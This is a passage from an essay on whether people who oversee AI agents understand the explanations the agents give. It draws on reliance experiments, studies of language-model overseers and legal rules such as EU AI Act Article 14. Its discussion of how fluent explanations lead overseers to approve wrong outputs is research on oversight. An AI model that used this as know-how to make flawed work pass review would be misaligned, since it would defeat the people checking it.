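The tester also tries a change that shouldn't matter, such as a new colour for the checkout page. If the reader predicts a different choice but the model repeats its original one, the stated condition may not have affected the choice. If the model's choice changes unexpectedly, the record may have omitted something that did affect it. Random variation could cause either result, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the record was false.

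Nobody has run the test yet, though Lumbroso audited ten such conditions from his own projects. All ten stated the consequence of being wrong ("we lose a week") rather than what would change the decision. Because the reader can be a colleague or another model, the test measures the record rather than a particular overseer. In Gaszczyk's terms, it measures whether the text puts a reader in a position to understand. The test covers the agent's choice but doesn't check the facts behind it. An agent that always overlooks expiring keys could behave exactly as its record would lead a reader to expect, and the change would still be unsafe.

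### Where should the pass mark be?

All these tests produce scores. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) measures how well someone understands a technology by the number and complexity of the "what if" questions they can answer, with the context determining which questions are relevant. Suppose two engineers each get nine out of ten, but one doesn't know what would happen to the log files and the other doesn't know what would happen if the keys expired early. Despite their equal scores, only the first is fit to approve the payments change.

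A short test also leaves a lot of uncertainty. Someone who would get a quarter of all such questions wrong still has about a 6% chance of answering ten out of ten correctly. To be 95% confident that the engineer would get fewer than one in a hundred wrong, the company would need her to answer about 300 in a row correctly. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) suggests asking for explanations too, because a good general explanation covers many questions that nobody has asked. If she says that the database keeps each key for a day and then deletes it, she has answered the question for every possible retry time.

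Kim thinks that regulators could set a minimum score for each field, and that no minimum makes sense without a context. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, reach a similar position by a different argument. They consider an explanation successful if further observations don't contradict what it led someone to believe about the system. They leave it to society or regulators to decide how long to keep looking for a contradiction.

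They are right not to derive a number from the idea of understanding, because the number depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the payments change requires 95% confidence, as in the earlier example, the useful pass mark is the score above which reviewers' approvals are right at least 95% of the time. The company could estimate that score from its records. A mistake about a new button colour would do little harm, so almost any score would be enough.

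### Explanations make people agree more

Experiments on explanations mostly measure whether people agree with an AI system and whether they are right to. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In a 2023 follow-up by Chen, Liao and colleagues, according to Lumbroso, showing people which features had influenced the system had the same effect, but showing them examples they could reason from improved their decisions. Si and colleagues (2024) found that explanations written by language models also made people rely more on wrong answers when checking facts, though the study had only 16 participants per condition.

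In the largest of the more recent experiments, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people were each asked eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from an AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The last column of the table is a calculation of how often people would have been right if Theta had been right 90% of the time and they had behaved the same way.

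| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | People right overall | People right if Theta were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74% |

(People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.)

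People agreed more with the system's answers, right or wrong, when they were given explanations. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Sources alone gave the best results in the experiment, but explanations would do better than sources with a more reliable system, because most of the gain would then come from agreeing more.

People could hardly tell good explanations from bad ones. Without sources, they rated how well the response justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. About two-thirds wanted to ask a follow-up question when the response had no explanation or sources, but only 28% did when it had an explanation, even when the answer was wrong. This may be the most worrying result for an overseer, since she is unlikely to find a flaw if the explanation stops her asking questions.

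Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent.

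Sources helped less than they could have because 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When people opened a source for a wrong answer, they ended up right 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they didn't open one. Those who opened sources may have been more careful people, so this difference doesn't show how much the sources helped.

### Acceptance and understanding

An explanation can lead an overseer to approve outputs more often without improving her understanding, so a rise in approvals is no evidence that the explanation informed her. If she understands more, the gap between her approval rates for right and wrong outputs should grow.

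The experiment by Palod and colleagues shows both effects. They gave people hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow some of the reasoning but could rarely solve the problems. There were five groups of 25 people. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

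| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points |
| The model's full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that reasoning traces persuaded people without informing them. People who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, so the gap between the two acceptance rates grew as much as it did with arguments on both sides. The two groups made different mistakes, though. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted fewer wrong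 answers, which matters more for a payments system than accepting more right ones. But each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance. Every group also accepted around half of the wrong answers, which is far too many for an overseer.

The ratings show more clearly that people accepted more answers when they felt they had understood the reasoning, but their judgements were not more accurate. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% of answers, and 67% of their judgements were correct.

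### The formats people prefer

People don't reliably prefer the explanations that help them most. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people the reasoning of the language model GPT-5 in six formats and planted a single error in some of the texts. These are the results for three of the formats.

| Format | Preferred it overall | Located the planted error | Saw an error in correct reasoning |
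|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |

The most popular format was a plan followed by its execution, but people located far fewer errors in it than in plain reasoning. They most often chose the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors, and they were partly right, since it came second in the test. Lim and colleagues emphasise that this format also produced the most false alarms. But each participant judged only one text per format, so the false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% probably represent about two people and five people. The difference in locating errors is much larger and more convincing.

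*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people who supervised a web-browsing agent. In the first of its three studies, each with 12 participants, the agent's log was long and repetitive, and people missed small but important errors. One participant believed the log's claim that the agent had added three items to a food order, although the browser showed only two. Ten of twelve attempts to calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes ended with the wrong answer.

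The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors faster with it, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were considerably more confident that the agent was right. The study had 12 participants, so these estimates are rough. Still, a company that measured only speed and satisfaction could easily consider such a tool a success, even if it made reviewers more confident in their mistakes.

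Prompting people to think harder doesn't always work either. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared prompts that encourage people to examine an AI system's plan for a piece of writing. People missed errors most often with "what if" prompts and least often with prompts about the plan's assumptions. The difference was significant but fairly small. "What if" questions may not be a good way to produce understanding, even if they are a good way to test it.

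### When the overseers are language models

Explanations can also make a reviewer too suspicious. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) collected 4,551 judgements of an assistant's recommendations. The overseers were five language models, and no human judged the same items.

In one of the 19 tasks, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville that is cheap and has good food and service. The assistant recommends either a restaurant that meets all three criteria or one that is too expensive. The overseer sees excerpts from customer reviews, including a complaint about an $80 meal, and must accept or reject the recommendation. The recommendation comes with either no account of the assistant's work, a short summary, a detailed account covering every criterion, or a detailed account with an added claim that the assistant double-checked the price.

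The overseers rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations on average, whatever account came with them, if any, so elaborate accounts did not fool them as had been feared. But when the reviews weren't labelled by restaurant, the overseers wrongly rejected 39% of *good* recommendations without an account and 60% with a detailed one. For the worst overseer, Qwen3-Next-80B, this rate rose from 58% without an account to 96% with the most elaborate one. The model was almost as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it rightly accepted one. The rates for two Claude Opus models changed much less.

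In about 60% of the wrongful rejections, the overseer's stated reason was that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. Adding labels eliminated this reason and greatly reduced the rejections, but three of the five models still rejected more good work as the accounts grew longer. When no review confirmed that a restaurant met a criterion, they often treated the restaurant as failing it. A more detailed account mentions more things to confirm, so such an overseer finds more reasons to reject the work.

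Suppose a company reviews 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are bad. At the average rates for unlabelled reviews, these overseers would reject about 370 good recommendations without an explanation and 570 with a detailed one. In exchange for those 200 extra rejections, they would catch about one more bad recommendation, which could be worthwhile if a missed error were a disaster. But the evidence against every bad recommendation in the study was in plain view, so the study doesn't show whether an elaborate explanation can hide an error that is hard to find, which is the situation in case C.

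People in the other experiments said yes more often when they received explanations, while these models said no more often. Neither change by itself shows better understanding. A company testing its reviewers, human or not, should therefore include sound work as well as flawed work, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error.

### Do explanations help only when they make checking easier?

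*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations so often disappoint because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. Suppose an AI system says that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, the person has to trust the system or solve the maze herself. If the system draws the path, she can check it in seconds. But if a system highlights the words that led it to call a film review positive, she learns what influenced it but still has to read the review to check the answer. Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, verifiability matters more than faithfulness.

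The paper's main evidence is a table of 29 results from earlier experiments, which shows whether a person with the AI system's help did better than either the person or the system alone.

| Did the explanation let people verify the answer? | Did the person and the system together do better than either alone? | Results |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but people did just as well without the explanation | 3 |
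| Yes | Yes | 5 |

The experiments by Bansal and colleagues fall in the middle row. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they could see the results when they did. They also treat verification as a matter of degree and suggest that a drawing of 90% of the path through the maze would still help. That is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because one can say that almost any helpful explanation must have made checking a little easier.

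Later work mostly fits the theory. Kim and colleagues found that sources, which people can check, helped participants reject wrong answers, whereas explanations alone did not. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who looked for errors in long reasoning traces found the traces repetitive and hard to follow, and turned to web searches and their own knowledge instead.

Two results are harder to explain by verification. The examples that Chen, Liao and colleagues used in 2023 improved decisions by giving people something to reason from, which isn't obviously a way of verifying an answer. Palod and colleagues chose problems that their participants couldn't check, yet among people who said they had no idea how to solve a problem, 59% of judgements were correct with a reasoning trace, compared with 47% without any explanation. Perhaps these people could still notice when a trace went wrong.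 To settle this, researchers would have to measure how long an explanation takes to check, or how reliably people can check it, before testing whether it improves decisions.

In the browser agent study, people found errors faster but did not become noticeably more accurate, which shows that easier checking isn't enough to improve accuracy. This is consistent with Fok and Weld's view, because they claim only that easier checking is necessary for an explanation to help.

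They also object to the usual way of scoring these experiments, which always counts agreeing with a wrong answer as a mistake. If a system is right 99.999% of the time and a person only 60%, she should normally follow it, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. They would judge her by whether she relied on whichever was more likely to be right. By that standard, the engineer in case B can reasonably approve a change that a reliable checker has passed, but the agent's explanation then adds nothing.

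If she has to judge the change herself, the agent could help her more by making its argument easier to check than by making it more fluent. It could show her the setting for how long the database keeps its keys next to the retry schedule. In case C she would see that the keys are kept for one day but retries continue for three, and she would reject the change. In case B she would see that the keys outlast the retries, but she would still need a test or a colleague to check the setting that governs simultaneous requests.

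## Do responsibility and the law require the overseer to understand?

If customers do pay twice, somebody will ask who approved the change. Companies have people approve what AI systems do partly so that someone can answer for it. But it seems unfair to blame a person for an outcome she couldn't have foreseen, so an overseer who doesn't understand what she approves may not be responsible for the result.

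### Herbert and April

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, develop this argument with the example of Herbert, a human resources manager. His company's AI system ranks job applicants, and it has ranked a Black woman called April low because of her race and gender. The argument goes like this:

1. Somebody should be responsible for such decisions. Herbert will take more care if people can blame him, and April should be able to demand that someone admit the wrong and apologise. If nobody is responsible, she is in the same moral position as the victim of a natural disaster. That seems wrong, since people built and used the system that harmed her.
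2. A person often has to make the final decision. If the system rejects April by itself, its developers and buyers may have had no way of predicting this. It may even be the least biased system anyone could build, in which case they did nothing wrong.
3. People are responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing, under the description that matters. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April. But if he can't find out why the system ranked her low, he isn't in a position to know that he is discriminating against her.
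4. Herbert therefore needs an explanation of the ranking. This can help even if the system never used April's race directly. If it relied on her college, her hobbies and her postcode, he might become suspicious and check how it ranked similar candidates.

In a second version of the example, Herbert has already put April among his top three candidates, for good but inconclusive reasons, and the system leaves her out. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so Baum and colleagues think any choice he makes is arbitrary. They conclude that without explanations, the system's advice is pointless when it agrees with Herbert and undermines his responsibility when it disagrees.

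This goes too far. Agreement from a reliable system can reasonably make Herbert more confident, and if they disagree, he can phone April's referees or ask a colleague. He could also compare his own record with the system's. Baum and colleagues accept that this sometimes works, but point out that it is hard to establish who has been good at choosing applicants. (It would be easier with payments, because customers complain when they pay twice.)

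They think the most useful explanations give the system's reasons, including how much weight each one had. Suppose Herbert knows that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, and the system has this information too. Because of the bribe, the system ignores April's degree and also treats the bribe as evidence of bad character. Herbert, who has few scruples, sees a rich and well-connected family as an asset to the company. If he learns only that the system would have recommended April had there been no bribe, he can't tell whether the bribe cancelled the benefit of her degree or counted against her. He needs to know because he agrees that the degree should be ignored but disagrees that the bribe should count against her.

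### Does the explanation have to be understood?

Baum and colleagues usually say that Herbert must have an explanation "available", which is a weaker requirement than understanding it. They are right not to ask for more, because if responsibility required actual understanding, overseers could avoid blame by never reading anything. Suppose that in case D, where the engineer approves without reading, the agent's argument contains a mistake that she would have noticed if she had read it. She doesn't understand the risk, but she is in a position to, and she is responsible if customers pay twice.

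But having the explanation somewhere in the file can't be enough, because a text in a language Herbert can't read wouldn't put him in a position to know anything. Baum and colleagues add that users must be able to understand the explanation, often quickly. This requirement is much the same as Gaszczyk's norm that a speaker should put her audience in a position to understand. But when it isn't met, Gaszczyk's view is that the explanation is a bad one, while for Baum and colleagues the overseer may not be responsible for what she decides.

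Case B shows that this excuse has limits. The engineer knows that she can't follow one step of a correct argument, so she could refuse to approve. Herbert has no such warning in the first version of his story, because he reasonably believes that an accredited system is unbiased. If the engineer approves anyway, without any check or advice from a colleague, she is knowingly approving something she can't assess, which is reckless, and people can fairly blame her for it.

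In case C, she follows an argument that is wrong but convinces her. If nothing gave her reason to ask when the keys expire, she wasn't in a position to know that customers would pay twice. She therefore has an excuse that she wouldn't have if she had failed to understand a step. A company that wants someone to answer for its payments system can't rely on her alone, and should also make somebody responsible for the quality of the explanations she receives.

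### What makes oversight effective

An overseer can be responsible without being useful, or the reverse. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and give four conditions an overseer must meet to do this.

| Condition | What it means | The engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a relevant difference | Met, if rejecting the change really stops it |
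| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation to reduce the risk | Doubtful in case B |
| Self-control | She can choose an action and carry it out | Doubtful in case D, if a long series of requests has worn down her attention |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | Presumably met |

An overseer can be unsure or ignorant about some things as long as she knows enough to achieve her objectives. In case B, the engineer arguably knows enough to avoid the danger, since she can refuse the change. But an overseer who refuses everything she can't follow will also block many good changes, including this one. Sterz and colleagues say that she needs to know about benefits as well as risks, so how much she has to understand depends partly on how much good a wrongly rejected change would have done.

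They also argue that the first three conditions are together enough for moral responsibility, and that an overseer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. Case D is a problem for this. The engineer is responsible because she could have read the argument, and she may sincerely want to protect customers, yet her oversight achieves nothing. Effective oversight requires her to have the relevant knowledge, whereas responsibility requires only that she could easily have had it. Sterz and colleagues could answer that she lacked self-control, which they illustrate with someone who can't keep her mind on the dull job of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles. But that answer doesn't fit an engineer who was just in a hurry.

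An overseer's power also affects how much she thinks she knows. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, people oversaw a system in a task that ended with a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These findings are about how people felt, not what they actually knew. Still, a company that gives its reviewers clear explanations but overrules them whenever they say no may make them feel less responsible for the results.

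### Can an accurate system do without explanations?

Some philosophers think that a sufficiently accurate system needs no explanations, because what matters is whether decisions turn out well. In answer to the worry about April, one of them, Maya Krishnan, argues that a company can find discrimination by comparing how the system treats different groups, without knowing how it works. Baum and colleagues point out that companies often lack data on characteristics such as sexual orientation, and that a system with good overall figures can still be biased against a few people with an unusual combination of characteristics. Comparing groups is still a useful check, but Herbert can't use it to find out what happened to April.

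Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, replies to these philosophers on their own terms, arguing that an accurate system doesn't guarantee good outcomes if a person makes the final decision. In one experiment that Buijsman cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. They were right 55.5% of the time without the advice and 53.9% with it, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one and spent less time on the task.

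These results show that accuracy isn't enough, but not that explanations would help. Other experiments have found that people often approve more wrong answers when the answers come with explanations. Buijsman accepts that current explanations often fall short, and proposes that companies avoid arrangements in which the system effectively decides and a person checks its output. Under this proposal, companies can still use systems that nobody understands, as long as a person can explain the final decision without referring to how the system works.

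For example, the engineer could design the payments change herself and have the agent look for ways it might charge someone twice. She would check each problem the agent found, and could then explain her decision by citing the tests she ran and the settings she chose. This would make her a much better overseer, but the company would lose most of the time it hoped to save by having the agent write the code.

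Buijsman's argument is about whether people may *use* opaque systems for important decisions, not whether such systems can justify a belief. So the engineer could have excellent evidence from a reliable checker even if the argument is right. Her company might still have a moral reason to want a decision she can explain.

### What Article 14 asks for

The European Union's AI Act has a rule on oversight for systems that it classes as high-risk, which include systems that screen job applicants. (A coding agent that maintains a payments system probably isn't one.) The European Commission's *Article 14* gives its wording as of July 2026. The provider of a high-risk system must supply it in such a way that the people who oversee it "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

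- properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems
- correctly interpret the output, taking into account the tools available for interpreting it
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt the system, for instance with a stop button.

This duty requires the provider to make understanding possible, not to achieve it. If a system comes with good tools and clear instructions, one overseer's misunderstanding doesn't show that the provider broke the rule. But if trained overseers regularly misunderstand the system, the provider has probably not enabled them to understand it. The words "properly" and "correctly" also rule out a system that only makes overseers *feel* that they understand. The organisation that uses the system has a separate duty to choose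 overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand the system's abilities and limits and what its output means, but not why a particular output is right. If the rule applied to the coding agent, the engineer would have to be able to learn, for example, that the agent often overlooks expiry times, and to tell whether "safe" means that the agent has proved something or only that it found no problem. She wouldn't necessarily have to be able to follow the step about the database setting. An overseer in case B could therefore have everything that Article 14 requires for her, though her difficulty with the step might still be a good reason to refuse.

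For systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces, the Act does require a result, because nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Verifying it means establishing that the system has the right person, but not how it recognised her. The requirement need not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

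Nobody has settled how much understanding is enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes it as a challenge to define when overseers sufficiently understand a system's limitations, and expects compliance testing to be complex. "What if" questions might help test this understanding. Because the duty is to enable overseers to understand, it would make more sense to test a sample of trained overseers than whoever was working when something went wrong.

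Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with certain listed uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The same regulation softened a separate duty for all AI systems. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff were literate in AI. They now have to take measures to support its development, so a company can comply even if some of its staff learn very little.

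### A refused phone contract

EU data protection law is stricter about what counts as an explanation. In the EU Court of Justice case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked how the agency had reached that finding, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. But the information it gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

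The court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise, intelligible and easily accessible. An expert in the Austrian proceedings had wanted the agency to disclose its mathematical formula, but the EU court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. CK should be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how far different data would have changed the result.

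So a legal explanation has to be faithful as well as intelligible. A complete list of a neural network's weights, which Erasmus and colleagues count as an explanation, would fail this test however accurate it was. The court didn't have to decide whether such a list is a bad explanation or no explanation. It said only that a formula or a list of steps isn't a "sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation", which suggests a minimum standard of quality that companies must meet. CK has to be in a position to understand the explanation, but the ruling doesn't make the agency responsible for whether she does. This fits Sovrano and Vitali's account of legal explanations.

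This ruling protects people affected by automated decisions, not overseers. It is meant to let CK give her point of view and contest the decision. It covers decisions that a system makes without meaningful human involvement, so there may be no overseer. The engineer couldn't use it to demand a clearer argument from the coding agent. A company could give every rejected customer a clear explanation while the employee who supervises its scoring system understood very little about the system.

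Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, argues that companies owe explanations both to the people a decision affects, who need grounds for trusting it, and to the people who make decisions, who need to be able to exercise their own judgement. Cheon treats this as a "prima facie" duty, meaning one that other duties can outweigh. For example, a hospital may reasonably prefer a more accurate diagnostic system to one that it can explain. Similarly, if the payments system were losing money every minute, the engineer might be right to approve a repair that nobody had time to explain. But on Cheon's view she would normally need a better reason than saving herself an hour of reading.

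### Void, open to challenge, or curable

Courts have long had to decide what happens when a public body does not give proper reasons for a decision, and they have reached at least three different answers.

- **The decision is void.** In *Société des usines à tubes de la Sarre v High Authority* (1957), a steel tube company challenged an official European opinion on its investment plans. The law required such opinions to state reasons, and this one didn't. The court held that without reasons the opinion didn't legally exist, so there was nothing to annul.
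- **The decision stands unless somebody challenges it.** Dover District Council in England gave permission for a large housing development in a protected landscape, without properly explaining why it had rejected its planning officers' advice. Countryside campaigners went to court, and in 2017 the UK Supreme Court agreed that the permission had to be quashed.
- **Better reasons can cure the defect.** In 1943, the US Supreme Court refused to uphold an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission against the managers of a company called Federal Water, because the reasons it had given didn't support the order. The Commission reconsidered, reached the same result for different reasons, and won in the same court in 1947. Both decisions are called *SEC v. Chenery*.

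Reasons can also be present but hard to understand. In *South Bucks District Council v Porter* (2004), the House of Lords, then the highest UK court, said that the reasons for a planning decision must be intelligible and adequate, and let the reader understand why the official decided as he did. But it had in mind readers who already knew the dispute, and it would overturn a decision only if the poor reasons had seriously disadvantaged the person complaining. It found the reasons in that case good enough. On this approach, unclear reasons still count as reasons, and how much their defects matter depends on the harm they cause.

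In the 1957 case, the court treated reasons as a success condition. This would be a bad rule for case B. If the engineer's approval were void whenever she had failed to understand, the company might discover months later that nobody had authorised a change that was working perfectly. Nor could anyone tell from the record which approvals were valid. A better rule would treat her approval as valid but open to challenge. Anyone who learned that she couldn't assess the change could then have it reviewed, and the company could keep the change running if stopping it would do more harm than leaving it in place.

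The *Chenery* cases suggest that, to repair the approval, the agent should explain the step again or the engineer's colleague should check it, and the engineer should then decide afresh. Writing a better argument and filing it under her original approval wouldn't be enough. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the US Supreme Court reviewed the approval of a highway through a park in Memphis. It wouldn't rely on statements that officials had prepared for the lawsuit, because these were rationalisations after the event. Likewise, a later explanation can show that the change is safe, but not that the engineer had good grounds when she approved it.

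The comparison with public bodies is limited because they owe their reasons to other people, whereas in case B the agent gives reasons to the person who decides. The agent's argument is more like an adviser's report to an official. A court that reviewed the engineer's approval the way courts review public bodies' decisions would look at *her* reasons. If she had written "our database specialist checked the setting", anyone could understand that reason and judge whether it was good enough, even though she can't follow the step herself. "The agent said it was safe" would be just as easy to understand, but it would not be an adequate reason.

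### What the powerful owe to the people they govern

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) derives a duty to explain from the power that AI systems give to those who run them. Its example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use when deciding whether to detain people before trial. The head of the company that makes COMPAS can influence these decisions across many parts of the country by telling its engineers to use a different definition of fairness, whereas an individual once had to go through legislatures or the courts to have such influence.

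Lazar argues that governing power is legitimate only if reasonably competent members of the community can determine that those who hold it are using it legitimately and have the authority to do so. Community members can't determine this unless the powerful explain their decisions. The powerful therefore have a duty to explain them to the whole community, not only to someone like CK whom a decision has harmed.

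Lazar says that explaining something means communicating information that *enables* an audience to reach a justified understanding of it. The information needed depends on the audience's abilities and goals. Someone who wants to build a Lego model of Hogwarts needs to know how to put it together, and an explanation that satisfies an expert may make no sense to anyone else. As in Article 14 and the ruling about CK, people must be able to understand, but it is up to them whether they do.

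The duty applies most clearly to governments and to platforms that decide what millions of people can say. It applies less to the payments company, unless that company can effectively stop people from buying things. It doesn't require each overseer to understand each decision. But citizens can't examine thousands of decisions about bail or welfare themselves, so they depend on judges, inspectors and other overseers to do it. If these overseers can't understand the decisions, the public has little reason to believe that anyone is using the power properly.

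This problem is older than AI. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes a trap: governments need experts to deal with complicated technology, but courts and voters can't understand what the experts do. The Supreme Court justice John Paul Stevens once admitted, during a case about air pollution rules, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency". He was in much the same position as the engineer in case B. Courts often responded by checking whether officials had followed the right procedure and given reasons, rather than whether they were right. This has come to take a lot of time and work. A recent change to one number in the US standard for fine particles in the air took three years and came with a 200-page introduction.

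Caputo proposes that courts should defer to government agencies that use AI if the agencies have properly audited their systems. Each agency would keep a file on what a system is for, how the agency tested it and which version it used. If an update effectively changed the rule the system applies, the agency would have to go through a new public procedure. A judge would then rely on the audit as the engineer relies on a proof checker, and would need to know how good the audit was but not how the system reached each result.

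Caputo also raises the more speculative possibility that research on interpretability and on supervising AI might eventually let courts verify the substance of an AI system's decisions. A court can't look inside a human official's head to see whether she rejected an application out of prejudice, so it asks for her reasons, and she may give false ones. If courts could inspect an AI system's decisions directly, inspection could replace some of the reason-giving that we now demand from officials.

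Perfect inspection of AI systems seems some way off, since researchers still struggle to interpret even some very small models. Even then, inspection would replace only part of what reasons do. It could show that a system had refused someone a benefit because of her savings and not her race, but it couldn't show that people with those savings *ought* to be refused. She can argue about that only if someone tells her the rule in terms she can understand.

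Researchers and companies that work on AI agents have started to treat understandability as a goal of its own. After an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026, the participants published ten principles for managing the risks of agents, which list "legibility" separately from auditability and human oversight. It makes sense to separate them, because an agent can produce a legible record that its overseer never reads, as in case D, and an attentive overseer with the power to stop an agent can still face an argument she can't follow, as in case B. The participants also warned that AI developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, so people may struggle to understand and verify the oversight itself.
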